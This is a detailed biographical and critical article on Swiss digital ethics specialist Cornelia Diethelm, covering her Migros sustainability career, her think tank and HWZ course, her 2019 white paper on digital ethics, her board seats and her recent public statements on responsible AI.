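# Cornelia Diethelm: Career, the Centre for Digital Responsibility and Public Role in Switzerland

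## Education and career before 2018

Cornelia Diethelm (born 1972) is a Swiss entrepreneur, lecturer and board member who works on digital ethics. Until 2018 she worked for Migros, one of the two big Swiss retailers, where she headed sustainability for eight years. That year she founded the Centre for Digital Responsibility, a digital ethics think tank, and she teaches at the Hochschule für Wirtschaft Zürich (HWZ), a business school. Netzwoche's *Wo Responsible AI heute noch zu kurz greift* (2026), an interview in a Swiss IT magazine, still introduces her by those two roles.

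Digital ethics is the study of which uses of data and digital technology, including AI, are right or wrong, and where limits should lie. Many of its cases concern things companies and authorities can already do, often legally. In *Digital responsibility*, a short article for the Swiss postal service, Diethelm (2019) asks whether a shop should charge one customer more than another for the same book because its software rates the first as better off, and whether a recruiter should analyse applicants' voices or faces. The field extends beyond business. *Digital Ethics (BID0863)*, a course outline from Bern University of Applied Sciences (BFH), also covers surveillance, intellectual property and human enhancement (using technology to extend what a body or mind can do).

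In *Digitale Ethik*, a white paper for HWZ, Diethelm and Sennhauser (2019) sort the questions of digital ethics into three groups: a technology's opportunities and their side effects, its risks, and its influence on how people see themselves. One of their cases is the Swedish town of Trelleborg, where an algorithm has decided since 2017 who receives welfare. The authorities consider it a success because the office now needs three staff instead of eleven. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch reported that citizens did not know an algorithm was making the decisions.

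Diethelm and Sennhauser argue that a risk assessment alone is not enough for such cases, because somebody still has to weigh the effects against a society's values. They use a list of eight values from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences, including privacy, non-discrimination, solidarity and transparency. For example, if the data correctly show that women drive more safely than men, car insurance premiums based on those data are accurate. A better algorithm still cannot settle whether the premiums are fair, because people disagree about how much solidarity should count against differences in risk. Diethelm and Sennhauser add that the European Court of Justice banned premiums that differ by sex because they undermine solidarity. The court in fact based its ruling on the equal treatment of men and women, though this does not affect the example.

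### Education

The fullest account of Diethelm's career is *Foundation board*, a web page of Ethos, the Swiss foundation for responsible investment on whose boards she sits. It has two nearly identical biographies of her, one for the foundation and one for its service company. Board members usually supply the material for such biographies, so the page is reliable enough for her job titles but much less so for her achievements.

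Both biographies list a master's degree in political and social sciences and economics. They also list a Master of Advanced Studies (MAS), a continuing-education qualification that people in Switzerland usually take alongside a job, but they differ on its subject. The service company's biography gives the subject as Digital Business, and the foundation's gives it as "Digital Business and Corporate Communications Management". The foundation's version probably combines two programmes, because Vontobel's *Machine* (2019), a video interview with a short profile from the Zurich bank, lists two later master's degrees, one in corporate communications and one in digital business. According to the bank, she studied politics, business administration and economics at the University of Bern.

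Neither Ethos nor Vontobel gives a year for any of these degrees or names the schools for the later ones. The date of the Digital Business degree would show whether Diethelm had turned to digital subjects while still at Migros.

None of the degrees is in philosophy or computer science, and the white paper reads as the work of people from other fields. It explains Kant's categorical imperative as the rule that you should not do to others what you would not want done to you, but Kant rejected that equation. Sennhauser may have drafted that passage. The white paper is sounder on prices, customers and company guidelines.

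### The canton of Bern and Jäggi Communications

Ethos mentions two posts outside Migros but dates neither, so it is unclear which came first. It lists both under communication and project management.

One of Diethelm's posts was deputy general secretary of the canton of Bern's department for construction, transport and energy. An undated portrait in the personnel magazine HR Today describes a department of about 1,000 staff, with work ranging from energy and water to roads, public buildings and land surveying, where conflicts of interest were a daily matter. The department is now called the Bau- und Verkehrsdirektion. According to one of its brochures, its civil engineering office maintains the cantonal roads, promotes cycling and walking, and helps municipalities build flood defences. Each of these tasks can set landowners, drivers and conservationists against one another.

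The general secretariat is the staff office of the politician who heads such a department. Bau- und Verkehrsdirektion's *Generalsekretariat* (2023), an organisation chart, shows a general secretary with two deputies and units for finance, personnel, translation and business for the cantonal government and parliament. Another unit drafts the department's replies in consultations, the Swiss procedure in which an authority sends a draft law to interested parties for comment before parliament debates it. The chart dates from long after Diethelm left, and the duties may have changed, but a deputy in such an office does much of the work of finding out who will object to a plan, and why, before the politician has to defend it.

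The other post was consultant at Jäggi Communications, an agency that later became Burson-Marsteller. Ethos names none of Diethelm's clients. Burson-Marsteller had a public affairs team, which handled clients' relations with politicians and officials. *Danielle von Rechenberg*, a CV on the website of the Swiss think tank Avenir Suisse, places her on that team from 2014 to 2018. It is unknown whether Diethelm did public affairs work at Jäggi.

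### Migros, 2007 to 2018

Gottlieb Duttweiler founded Migros in 1925, and its customers have long been able to become its owners. Regional cooperatives run the supermarkets and jointly own the Federation of Migros Cooperatives, the central body in Zurich that employed Diethelm. Migros' *Reporting Academy* page lists 2.3 million cooperative members, in a country of about nine million people. The wider group includes a bank, a discount chain and an online retailer.

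Ownership on that scale changes what people expect of a company. Few supermarket chains get the reaction that Migros did when it announced in 2024 that it would shed subsidiaries and cut about one job in ten. Schilliger (2024) described people as upset about what had become of "their" Migros and half wondering whether they were to blame.

Diethelm joined Migros in 2007 as head of issue management, according to Ethos. Issue management means spotting early on which public controversies may affect an organisation, and preparing its response. For a retailer, these controversies often start far from its shops. In 2020, for example, after Diethelm had left, Migros banned wool from farms that practise mulesing, the removal of skin around a Merino sheep's tail without anaesthetic. Most shoppers have never heard of mulesing, but an issue manager has to know about such practices and have a response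 ready before television journalists ask about them.

From 2010 to 2018 she was head of sustainability and issue management for the Migros group. Combining the two subjects in one job suggests that the group treated its environmental and social record at least partly as a possible source of public criticism, though many companies organise the work this way and it is not necessarily cynical.

The best-known product of those years was Generation M, a campaign that began in 2012. *From generation to generation*, part of Migros' company history, describes 34 "binding promises" to the next generation on health, consumption, employment, the environment and society. In one, Migros promised a seven-year-old called Noah that it would keep collecting and recycling more PET bottles than any other Swiss retailer. A Migros status list as of 31 December 2013 includes less sugar in yoghurt, healthier takeaway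 food, language courses for migrants and a billion francs for leisure, education and culture.

It is reasonable for a company to name a goal publicly and then report whether it met it, because any failure is then at least visible. But Migros chose the goals, and some of them demanded little. A very large retailer has an advantage in collecting the most bottles, and "go on collecting" implies that Migros already collected the most. The billion francs probably overlapped with the Culture Percentage, a contribution from turnover that Migros had written into its statutes in 1957. The sugar promise is better because it meant changing a product that people were already buying.

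Migros' *Environment & Commitment*, part of its 2019 annual reporting, calls the objectives "specific and measurable" and lists two promises kept that year, one on environmental education with the conservation organisation WWF and one on free places for children at running events. The Migros report for 2020 puts the number kept at eleven. The programme therefore continued after Diethelm left, which is some evidence that it was well designed. However, the counts are the company's own and mean little without the number of promises that fell due.

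WWF was also the main outside partner. WWF's *Partnership with Migros-Genossenschafts-Bund 2019* dates the strategic partnership to 2009 and a joint programme on the environmental impact of fruit and vegetables to 2017. WWF is not an impartial source, since Migros paid it between one and three million francs in 2019 alone.

Very little of this can be attributed to Diethelm personally. The WWF partnership began the year before she took over sustainability. Generation M and the fruit and vegetable programme both started while she was head of sustainability, so she probably played some part in them, but none of these accounts names her as their creator. Migros traces the values behind Generation M to Duttweiler.

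According to Migros' *Sustainability governance*, the Federation's board of directors now holds final strategic responsibility and delegates sustainability to the head of a department for personnel and "Commitment", who reports to the president of the executive board. If the arrangement was similar in the 2010s, Diethelm prepared and ran policy that her superiors approved.

The scope of the job is also somewhat unclear. Ethos' biographies say she headed sustainability "for the Migros group", while an earlier notice, Ethos (2019), describes her as sustainability manager of the Federation. The difference matters because Migros describes a later strategy as the first comprehensive one for the entire group, including the discounter Denner, the online retailer Digitec Galaxus and Migros Bank. WWF's *Partnership with Migros Group 2025* dates that strategy's publication to the beginning of 2025.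 Diethelm may well have advised the whole group, but she had no common strategy to hold all of it to.

The record supports a narrower claim, that Diethelm spent eleven years at a company the public watches closely and worked on voluntary commitments for most of that time.

### From sustainability to digital ethics

Diethelm does not seem to have publicly explained why she left Migros. She came closest in *Digital Ethics*, an interview with Surber (2020) for the digital agency Unic, where she said she had noticed a clear desire in society to reflect on what new technologies can and cannot do and how they affect everyday life. That explains why she expected an audience more than why she wanted to do the work.

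Six years later, Netzwoche asked her what still fascinated her about the subject. She named the variety of opportunities and risks, and how quickly the focus of public discussion moves. Before ChatGPT, she said, the focus was on discrimination, manipulation and surveillance, and now it is on jobs, human judgement and the safety of AI agents. She looks at the field as an issue manager would, whereas a philosopher would be more likely to start from a principle and an engineer from a system.

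The link between the two careers is therefore an inference, but her early writing on digital ethics gives it decent support. In her article for the postal service, Diethelm argues that what is feasible is not automatically acceptable, and that companies should care because they may damage their relations with customers. Some of the examples in this article and in a text she wrote with Sennhauser could have come from a supermarket, although neither text mentions Migros. In the article, she warns about the data trail people leave when they use a customer card, and Migros runs one of the country's largest loyalty schemes. Diethelm and Sennhauser illustrate acceptable price changes with a strawberry slice that a big grocery chain sells at half price at six in the evening because it expires that day. They say nobody minds, since the reason is obvious and the discount keeps food from being thrown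 away.

Diethelm and Sennhauser also advise companies to write down what they will do with data and what they will deliberately not do, which has the same form as a Generation M promise. She told Surber that voluntary obligations take effect much faster than regulation and are more efficient in many areas, provided that the company stays credible. She calls it "ethics washing" when a company announces ethical principles for the sake of its reputation but does not act on them. The term is modelled on greenwashing, a charge that any head of sustainability at a large retailer spends time answering. In her view, ethics washing destroys the trust that the principles were meant to create and leads to regulation.

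Voluntary commitments are open to the same doubt here as in sustainability, because companies choose their own promises and tend to choose ones they can keep. Diethelm does not rely on them alone. The white paper argues that the market cannot meet every new challenge by itself, and it calls for a federal commission on digital ethics and stronger data protection commissioners.

Her years at Migros may still explain less than the resemblance suggests. Her degree in digital business could have led her to digital ethics more directly, if she took it before 2018. Vogel reports in *Von null auf hundert* that Migros' own fund for pioneering projects supported ethix, a Swiss laboratory for the ethics of innovation that advises companies on matters such as customer data, from 2018 to 2021. Diethelm has no known connection to that grant, but it shows that digital ethics had reached Migros by another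 route in the year she left.

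## The Centre for Digital Responsibility and teaching at HWZ

Diethelm founded the Centre for Digital Responsibility (CDR), a think tank, in early 2018. It was a business from the start, and Vontobel describes it as "her own company".

### The think tank and the company

Ethos (2024), introducing a podcast with Diethelm, uses a different, later name and calls her the founder of "the Shifting Society think tank". She owns and runs the company Shifting Society AG, according to HR Festival's *Cornelia Diethelm*, a speaker page for a trade fair in March 2026. In October 2026, Netzwoche still used the older name, introducing her as founder of the CDR.

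OnlineInfo.ch's *Shifting Society AG* (2026), an unofficial copy of commercial register data from May 2026, lists Shifting Society as an active company limited by shares, with a capital of 100,000 francs, the legal minimum for that form. Diethelm chairs its two-member board. The company's registered purpose is to provide services and trade in products for the digital transformation "at the intersection of business, science, society and politics" (in translation). The purpose doesn't mention ethics, but Swiss companies tend to register broad purposes, so little can be concluded from the omission.

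The CDR does not seem to have its own entry in the commercial register. It may be a trading name of Shifting Society AG, or the AG may be the original company renamed. Diethelm could also have started as a sole trader, since Swiss law does not require sole traders with a turnover below 100,000 francs to register. A full official extract, with the founding date and any former names, would probably show which is right. In any case, anyone who hires the CDR today is most likely hiring Shifting Society AG.

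Very little is known about the CDR's finances. Swiss law does not require small unlisted companies to publish accounts, and Diethelm does not appear to have published any accounts or a list of clients or sponsors. The CDR's services suggest that its income came from fees.

### What the CDR offered

In January 2020 Diethelm listed those services for Surber: a monthly trend report called "Digitale Ethik", an annual conference called Shift with related projects, talks, expertise and consulting, all for companies and organisations in German-speaking countries. Apart from the trend report, these are services a consultancy could offer. The 2019 white paper, the longest text on digital ethics that Diethelm is known to have co-written in those years, came out under HWZ's name.

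Shift is the best documented of these activities, because other people wrote about it. Zahn (2022), in *Shift 2022*, calls it "the leading Swiss conference on digital ethics". This praise is weak evidence, because Zahn worked with the Swiss Digital Initiative, which had just hosted a session there. Zahn's account of the session is more useful. The Swiss Digital Initiative, which awards a Digital Trust Label to online services, explained what the label covers using the example of opening a bank account online. It heard criticism that outsiders could mistake the label for a "free pass" for the whole organisation, when it applies to a single service or even part of one.

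SocietyByte's *Digital & AI Literacy as a Pillar of Digital Responsibility* (2023) is a participant's report on the following year's conference. Markus Zimmer of the Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW) spoke about deceptive designs, the tricks on websites and in apps that get people to buy something or sign up when they did not mean to. In the study he presented, people noticed the tricks, but this did not affect whether they intended to buy or recommend the service. Zimmer and another speaker called for users to understand the technology better, though Zimmer's study suggests that this may not help much.

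Diethelm's contribution was about people analytics, the analysis of data about a company's own employees. She considers corporate culture decisive, and pointed out that Amazon and Swiss Post approach people analytics quite differently even though both are in logistics. In her view, a company should explain what the analysis is for, who benefits and which values guide it. This is sensible advice for a company that already means well, but it is less useful to people who work for one that doesn't, because employees cannot enforce a culture. Sarah Degallier Rochat, who wrote the report, raises the same difficulty in connection with a talk on voice and face recognition, noting that people may not feel free to refuse when the other side has more power.

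Ethos also spoke at the 2023 conference. It had rated 40 companies on their digital responsibility. They averaged 23 points out of 100, up from 11 in 2021, and the telecoms company Swisscom scored by far the highest, with 87. Diethelm sits on Ethos' boards, so part of the programme came from an organisation she is involved in, which is hard to avoid in such a small field.

The latest clearly documented conference was in 2023, and there is no clear evidence of the trend report after 2020. Diethelm still gives talks. At the HR Festival in March 2026, she was the guest on a live podcast about why AI quickly becomes a risk. Shifting Society AG presumably still does consulting, but no public record confirms it.

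### "First" and "independent"

Vontobel credits Diethelm with "the first Swiss think tank for digital ethics". Whether that is true depends almost entirely on how narrowly one defines "think tank" and "digital ethics". The University of Zurich already had its Digital Society Initiative, which promotes independent reflection on digital transformation and supports policy-making, according to DataCareer's *Digital Society Initiative DSI*. The initiative held public events in 2018, including one on artificial intelligence in medicine. It is a university centre with a subject wider than ethics, so it does not strictly refute the claim. The ethics laboratory ethix, which Migros' fund began supporting in 2018, is closer in subject.

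The claim is therefore defensible in a narrow sense, but it does not mean that nobody in Switzerland was working on these questions before Diethelm. It appears in a short profile probably based on information Diethelm supplied, and other profiles from the time describe the CDR more modestly. The one beneath Diethelm's article for the postal service calls it "a digital ethics think tank".

"Privately owned" would be a more accurate description of the CDR than "independent", the word Surber uses to introduce it. The CDR is independent in the sense that no university, party or corporation is known to own it. But Diethelm says in her first answer in the same interview that the think tank supports companies and organisations, and a consultancy depends on its clients. It therefore has a reason not to criticise them in public, and a weaker reason not to criticise companies that might hire it later.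 There is no evidence that Diethelm ever softened a judgement for this reason, but outsiders cannot check without a list of clients.

### The CAS Digital Ethics

Diethelm's teaching is the better documented half of her work. She was already head of a study programme at HWZ when the white paper appeared in 2019. In January 2020 she told Surber that she ran a new course and a seminar on digital ethics at the school.

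The course is a Certificate of Advanced Studies (CAS), a shorter continuing-education qualification than an MAS. According to an HWZ factsheet from January 2022, it lasts one semester, from February to June, with 18 days of teaching on Fridays and Saturdays so that participants can keep a full-time job. Applicants need a degree and two years of relevant work experience, or something equivalent. Participants write a thesis, reflect on it and take an oral examination. The certificate is worth 15 ECTS credits. At 25 to 30 hours of work per credit, the course should take roughly 375 to 450 hours, perhaps 150 of them in class.

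HWZ aimed the course at decision-makers, project leaders and staff units, who were to learn to identify ethical problems with technologies such as AI, work out solutions and introduce them in their own companies. HWZ's case for the course is that invasions of privacy, opaque business models and discriminatory automated decisions matter because they make customers mistrust companies. It is odd to locate the harm there, since software that rejects a job applicant because of her sex wrongs her even if no customer hears of it. But the argument is probably a good way to persuade employers to pay the fees, and Diethelm makes the same argument in her own articles.

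Participants could also count the certificate towards HWZ's MAS in Digital Business. Diethelm holds an MAS with that title, so she may have come to the school as a student.

The course still seems to be running. HWZ's *From the CAS thesis to a pilot project against bullying* (2026) is an interview with a graduate who had worked in marketing and management. She began her thesis with the ethics of social media design, then moved on to cyberbullying. She considered building an AI assistant that children could turn to, but found she lacked the resources. Teachers and psychologists liked her focus on bystanders, and she turned it into a workshop with flipcharts for a year 6 class. She says there would have been no pilot without HWZ, though the school publishes such interviews to attract students. The project ended up some distance from digital ethics, which suggests that the course gives participants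 a great deal of freedom.

HWZ does not say in the interview who runs the course now. Ethos' biographies call Diethelm head of studies, whereas Netzwoche calls her a lecturer. Both can be true, since heads of such courses normally teach on them too, but she may also have handed over the post. It is also unclear whether the course still has the same number of days and credits as in 2022.

HWZ's competitors include BFH, whose CAS *Digital Responsibility & Risk* carries 12 credits and costs 8,500 francs for 16 days of teaching, and the Lucerne University of Applied Sciences and Arts (HSLU), which advertises a CAS in Digital Ethics Management in *Thinking and realizing digitalization sustainably*. Employers and professionals evidently pay for this kind of training, as Diethelm told Surber they would.

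### The 2019 white paper

The 26-page white paper that Diethelm wrote with Peter Sennhauser is the fullest statement of her approach from those years. It is closer to a long magazine feature than to research. Diethelm and Sennhauser address their three groups of questions mostly through cases.

One of the risks concerns voice recordings. PostFinance (the postal service's bank) and Swisscom recorded customer service calls and computed voiceprints that could identify the callers. Customers could refuse, but only eight per cent did. Diethelm and Sennhauser cite experts who say a voice may also contain signs of heart trouble, Parkinson's disease or depression. The same recording could therefore be used to assess the health of customers who had only accepted a voiceprint in place of a password.

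The part on self-understanding is the most philosophical. Matt McMullen, who makes sex robots, holds that nobody has the right to forbid a person to be happy with a machine. The ethicist Kathleen Richardson replies that such robots embody an idea of sex in which consent does not matter, and that offering them to people with violent or paedophile fantasies would legitimise abuse. Diethelm and Sennhauser report the dispute without trying to resolve it. They do the same with autonomous weapons, ending with the Red Cross's view. This is fine for an introduction for managers, but it does not show readers how to decide such cases.

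What they offer for that purpose is the list of values from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW). In full, it consists of:

- protection of privacy
- non-discrimination
- informational self-determination, meaning that people decide what happens to data about them
- control of one's own digital identity
- contextual integrity, meaning roughly that information should stay within the setting in which someone gave it, so that what a patient tells a doctor does not reach an employer
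- property rights and copyright
- solidarity
- transparency

SATW drew up the list for a study of big data, so four of the eight values are about control over personal information, and these overlap heavily. They fit the voiceprint very well but barely apply to robots or weapons. The list does not rank the values or explain what to do when two of them conflict.

### Would people still share the risk?

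Diethelm and Sennhauser take such a conflict furthest in their discussion of insurance. They write that people pool their money because nobody knows who will suffer a misfortune. If data could identify that person in advance, would the others still pay in, or would they expect everyone to carry their own risk?

Suppose that 1,000 people each face a one per cent chance of losing 50,000 francs this year. About ten of them will suffer the loss, which comes to 500,000 francs in total, so a premium of 500 francs each covers it, leaving aside the insurer's costs. Nearly everybody who dislikes risk will want to join out of self-interest.

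Now suppose that better data let insurers split the group in half, with two losses expected in one half and eight in the other. A fair premium is 200 francs for the safer half and 800 for the riskier half. An insurer that keeps charging everyone 500 will lose the safer customers to a rival that charges them a little over 200, and will then have to raise its price for the rest. This can happen even if no customer objects to solidarity in principle, as long as one insurer uses the data and customers compare prices.

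With perfect prediction, the insurance market disappears. The fair premium is zero for 990 people and 50,000 francs, the full loss, for the other ten. Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect. Information that arrives before people have insured themselves can make insurance impossible and leave them worse off than if they hadn't known.

Diethelm and Sennhauser call the original arrangement the solidarity principle, but their argument needs a distinction between solidarity and prudence that they do not make. People who pool their money because they do not know who will be hit are being prudent. The 990 show solidarity in the stricter sense if they know that they are safe and pay their 500 francs anyway. Once prediction can identify them as safe, their only reason to pay is a moral one.

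There is a decent argument that the 990 should pay. Before anyone ran the calculation, all 1,000 would have agreed to share the loss, and it seems unfair to withdraw after learning that you were lucky. But some risks depend on behaviour. A careful driver can reasonably ask why she should pay for a reckless one, and charging reckless drivers more may persuade them to slow down. Unlike pooling, prediction can also prevent losses. These points are much weaker when people cannot change their risk, as with an inherited disease.

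Diethelm and Sennhauser apply the same idea to health insurance. With enough bonuses and surcharges for diet or visits to the gym, they argue, each person would end up bearing their own risk, and one might as well abolish the insurer. They are right about where the principle leads, but if they mean this as a forecast for Switzerland, they overlook the law. Parliament has made basic health insurance compulsory, so healthy people cannot leave the pool, and insurers may not charge a sick adult more than a healthy one for the same cover. Whether premiums should reflect individual risk remains an open question for supplementary policies and most other kinds of insurance.

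### The recommendations and what became of them

At the end of the white paper, Diethelm and Sennhauser advise companies to adopt written rules on data, make somebody responsible for digital ethics, train staff, and have independent third parties test whether customers accept an innovation. For larger projects, they recommend consulting an independent ethics board. Diethelm also wrote a chapter on such boards for a volume on corporate digital responsibility (a company's responsibility for the effects of its data and technology) from the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. The chapter's title calls the boards a strong signal, both inside and outside the company. Companies engaged in ethics washing also want to send such a signal, so a board's value depends largely on whether it can stop a project or publish its objections.

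This advice may be good, but much of it creates demand for what Diethelm and HWZ sell. The CDR offered expertise and consulting, the school offers training, and the white paper even recommends further education to politicians and private individuals.

Diethelm and Sennhauser also make individuals responsible for studying privacy notices carefully and saying no where necessary. This is the weakest of the recommendations, because they observe in the same white paper that people click such notices away for lack of time and interest, and that the legally required information does not work in everyday life. They conclude that new solutions are needed.

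Their main proposal for the state was a federal commission on digital ethics to advise the Federal Council (the Swiss government) and follow developments abroad, especially in the EU. Switzerland's existing national commission on biomedical ethics offered a model. There is no sign that the government ever appointed one for digital ethics. It has relied on existing departments for AI, and in 2025 it put the department responsible for communications in charge of regulation, together with the justice and foreign ministries.

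Other proposals fared somewhat better. Diethelm and Sennhauser wanted ethical principles for the federal government, the cantons and the municipalities. The federal administration now has guidelines on AI, but in a statement quoted in slides from BFH, the Federal Council said that these apply only to the administration and that it cannot judge whether private companies follow them. The guidelines do not bind the cantons or municipalities, which run most schools and police forces. Diethelm and Sennhauser considered education and security among the most sensitive areas. They also asked for a stronger federal data protection commissioner. Since September 2023 the commissioner has been able to issue binding orders. Before that, the commissioner could usually only make recommendations. The government had proposed that reform in 2017, two years before the white paper was published.

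## Board seats and public statements on AI since 2019

Diethelm took her first known outside board seat in June 2019, when the Centre for Digital Responsibility was in its second year. By the summer of 2022 she had three more. A Swiss board sets strategy and appoints and supervises management, so she can hold these part-time posts alongside her own company and teaching.

### Ethos

Two Geneva pension funds set up the Ethos Foundation to promote responsible investment. The foundation is the main shareholder of Ethos Services SA, which manages funds, advises pension funds on how to vote at general meetings, and raises problems with companies on investors' behalf.

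The shareholders of Ethos Services unanimously elected Diethelm to its board on 13 June 2019. In its notice of the election, Ethos cited her "extensive experience in sustainability and digitalisation", which it called central topics in its own work. She had headed sustainability at Migros for eight years but had run a digital ethics think tank for less than two, so Ethos probably chose her for the combination. The notice also listed her as CEO of Shifting Society AG, so the company existed alongside the think tank by mid-2019, before the think tank took the same name.

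In June 2020 she also joined the board of the Ethos foundation as an "independent" member, which seems to mean that no pension fund appointed her. Since then she has represented the foundation on the board of the Ethos company, so the two seats are close to a single role. Ethos also lists her on the company's ESG&D Committee, which covers environmental, social and governance matters; the D presumably stands for digital. By 2021 Ethos was rating companies on their digital responsibility. Diethelm is a likely person to have pushed for this, but it is not known who proposed it.

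### Metron and Sparkasse Schwyz

Metron AG is the parent of a group of planning firms in Brugg, west of Zurich. The firms work on land use, transport, landscape and architecture, according to OnlineInfo.ch's *Metron AG* (2026). According to Ethos, Diethelm became vice-chair of Metron AG in June 2021. The register data confirm the post but not the date, and they list no chair, so they are probably incomplete. graph.swiss' *Metron Raumentwicklung AG* and *Metron Architektur AG* show her as vice-chair of two other companies in the group. Groups often put the same people on several boards, so these seats should not count as separate achievements.

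Of all her mandates, Metron has the least obvious connection to digital ethics, but it fits her earlier post in the canton of Bern's construction department.

Diethelm joined the board of Sparkasse Schwyz in June 2022, according to Ethos. The bank's annual report, *Geschäftsbericht 2025* (2026), gives the date of her election as 20 May and is probably the more reliable source. Sparkasse Schwyz, founded in 1812, is the oldest regional bank in Switzerland. The municipality of Schwyz owns 82.6 per cent of it, and its balance sheet was about 2.1 billion francs at the end of 2023, according to its *Geschäftsbericht 2023*.

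The board has seven members, including an architect, a lawyer, an auditor and an electrician who is also qualified in telecommunications. In 2025 it held six ordinary meetings and a one-day strategy seminar, and its members received a total of 156,000 francs, an average of about 22,000 each. The bank does not explain why it wanted Diethelm. Her digital background is a likely reason, since Pirmin Zehnder, who chaired the board when she joined, had pushed for digitalisation from the start of his time there.

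Her term ran until the general meeting of 13 May 2026, and it is not certain that the shareholders re-elected her. Ethos still lists the seat on a page that also names a director who joined in June 2026. This is weak evidence that she was re-elected, because organisations often update one biography without updating the others.

The annual report describes Diethelm's second degree as "MAS Digital Business HWZ", so she was a student at the school where she now teaches.

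### Datenschutzpartner, VUD and the Green Business Award

According to Ethos, Diethelm is also a co-owner of Datenschutzpartner AG ("data protection partner"). OnlineInfo.ch's *Datenschutzpartner AG* (2026) gives the company's purpose as legal services, especially in information technology and the internet. The lawyer Martin Steiger chairs its three-member board. Diethelm is a member with sole signature, so she can sign contracts for the company alone. The Swiss commercial register lists the board members of such a company but not its shareholders, so it cannot confirm that she is a co-owner.

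According to Ethos' biographies, Diethelm sits on the advisory board of the Verein Unternehmens-Datenschutz (VUD), an association for data protection in companies, and on the jury of the Green Business Award, a Swiss prize for environmental innovation in business. The biographies give no dates for these smaller roles, and neither is independently confirmed. There is no particular reason to doubt them, but they may have ended, since people tend to leave such roles without an announcement and the roles often stay in biographies for years.

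### Individual prices and fairness, June 2019

Thirteen days after the Ethos election, the Swiss postal service published *Digital responsibility A gold rush for whom?* (2019), Diethelm's article on business models built on data. Much of it is about prices that software sets for each customer. She finds it especially questionable to hide affordable offers from customers with money or to charge an extortionate price to somebody who needs a product urgently. She thinks most people accept a day pass that costs more in fine weather, because the reason is understandable.

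An understandable reason isn't enough to make a higher price acceptable, since people also understand why a shop charges more in an emergency. They probably accept the day pass because all customers pay the same on a given day and most can come on another day.

Diethelm also writes that individual prices aimed solely at profit come at the customers' expense. This is often true, but not always. Suppose an e-book costs nothing to copy and has two potential buyers, one willing to pay 30 francs and the other 12. If the shop must set a single price, it earns 30 francs by charging 30 and only 24 by charging 12, so it charges 30 and the second customer goes without. With individual prices, the second customer gets the book for 12 and the first still pays 30.

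If the second customer would pay 18 francs instead, the best single price is 18, which brings in 36 francs. Individual prices would raise the first customer's bill from 18 to 30 for the same book, and the whole gain would go to the shop. Diethelm's objection fits this case. Only the shop has the data, so customers cannot tell which case they are in. That is a decent reason for her advice to use such pricing in moderation.

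The article also argues that technology is never neutral in use, because people choose the data and the purpose. Her example is Amazon's software for ranking job applications. According to Surber, women were a minority of Amazon's employees, and the software treated female attributes as a disadvantage. In 2019, Diethelm proposed internal guidelines and quality criteria as the remedy. But Amazon's staff found the fault by checking how the software treated applications, and a guideline against discrimination would not have revealed it.

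### Ethics boards and ethics washing, January 2020

Diethelm told Surber that awareness of digital ethics varied enormously between companies and depended on individuals, not company size. She said she had been pleasantly surprised by how interested people, including board members, were in ethical questions. Her impression of Swiss business was probably too favorable, since people who invite a specialist in digital ethics are already interested in the subject. The companies that Ethos rated in 2021 did very badly on digital responsibility.

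To help companies avoid ethics washing, Diethelm recommended guidelines with the governance to carry them out, credible decision-makers, trained employees and a culture where people can discuss sensitive subjects. She particularly emphasized external ethics boards, which bring in extra knowledge and are not subject to a company's internal logic.

An American case partly supports her on this point. In 2022 Axon, which makes Tasers and other police equipment, announced that it was developing Taser-equipped drones to stop school shootings, although most of its AI ethics board had opposed an earlier, more modest version of the idea. Nine members resigned, and Axon paused the project. The board had no power to block projects, but its members had careers elsewhere and could resign publicly with little risk to their livelihoods, which employees can seldom do.

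### Swiss companies and personnel work, 2024 to 2026

In April 2024 Diethelm was the guest on an Ethos podcast about whether Swiss companies use digital tools responsibly. In its own summary of the episode, Ethos calls the picture "rather disappointing", though that verdict may not be Diethelm's. Ethos also distinguishes the responsibility of every company that uses digital tools, including almost all small ones, from the responsibility that applies only to companies that develop them.

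The distinction is useful because a company can do harm with software it did not write. A shop that buys a chatbot can decide whether to let it handle complaints, even though the shop cannot retrain the model behind it.

Ethos introduces her on that page as a "Zurich-based expert" and founder of a think tank, but does not mention that she sits on Ethos's boards. The omission is minor and she may have had no part in it, but it is a little awkward for an organisation that asks companies to be open about their governance.

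The talk at the HR Festival in March 2026 was a half-hour live podcast by HR Today. The festival announced it under the title "Discrimination, Black Box, False Promises: Why AI Quickly Becomes a Risk". If recruiting software is a black box, meaning that users cannot see the reasons for its results, a recruiter cannot easily tell whether it discriminated against a rejected applicant.

### Responsible AI, October 2026

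Diethelm's interview with Netzwoche is her fullest recent statement on AI. Asked whether her attitude had changed in the past two years, she said she still sees AI as a technology whose use people have to decide on. But contact with people from different industries and walks of life has changed her sense of what is urgent. She now thinks managers and employees need to understand AI better and think more critically, because those who do not know roughly how it works trust its results too much or use it where it does not belong.

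Diethelm sees a shift in public discussion since ChatGPT, from topics such as discrimination to jobs, human judgement and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). The older problems have not gone away, and the title of a talk she gave seven months earlier began with the word "discrimination".

For Diethelm, responsible AI begins with the decision about which problem the system should solve. The term usually refers to a later stage, using AI carefully, with checks for bias, security and privacy. A care home might, for example, buy a chatbot for lonely residents that protects their data, gives accurate answers and treats everyone alike. The chatbot would pass most of these checks, but it would still be the wrong purchase if what the residents lack is visitors.

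She gives similar examples, saying that AI cannot do away with the shortage of resources in schools and health care or the need for social contact. Taken strictly, the claim about resources is too strong. The algorithm in Trelleborg, the Swedish town in her white paper with Sennhauser, let the welfare office manage with far fewer staff. Software can replace much of the labour of processing applications, and hospitals and schools have plenty of such work too. Her claim is much stronger for the parts of teaching and nursing that consist of paying attention to someone. A hospital that automates its paperwork can give nurses more time for patients or employ fewer nurses, and she wants people to notice this kind of decision.

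She says responsible AI also requires companies to build up their own knowledge and adopt an ethical guideline, because people remain responsible for the results and any harm. Courts have tended to agree. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The principle that people are responsible leaves open the harder question of which people, since the maker of the model, the company that uses it and the employee who relied on its answer can each blame the others.

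Asked where aspiration and reality are furthest apart, Diethelm said that companies can write fine documents quickly but often do not take the time to assess a new use of AI as a whole. As a result, she said, customers get wrong answers and recruitment processes reject well-qualified people.

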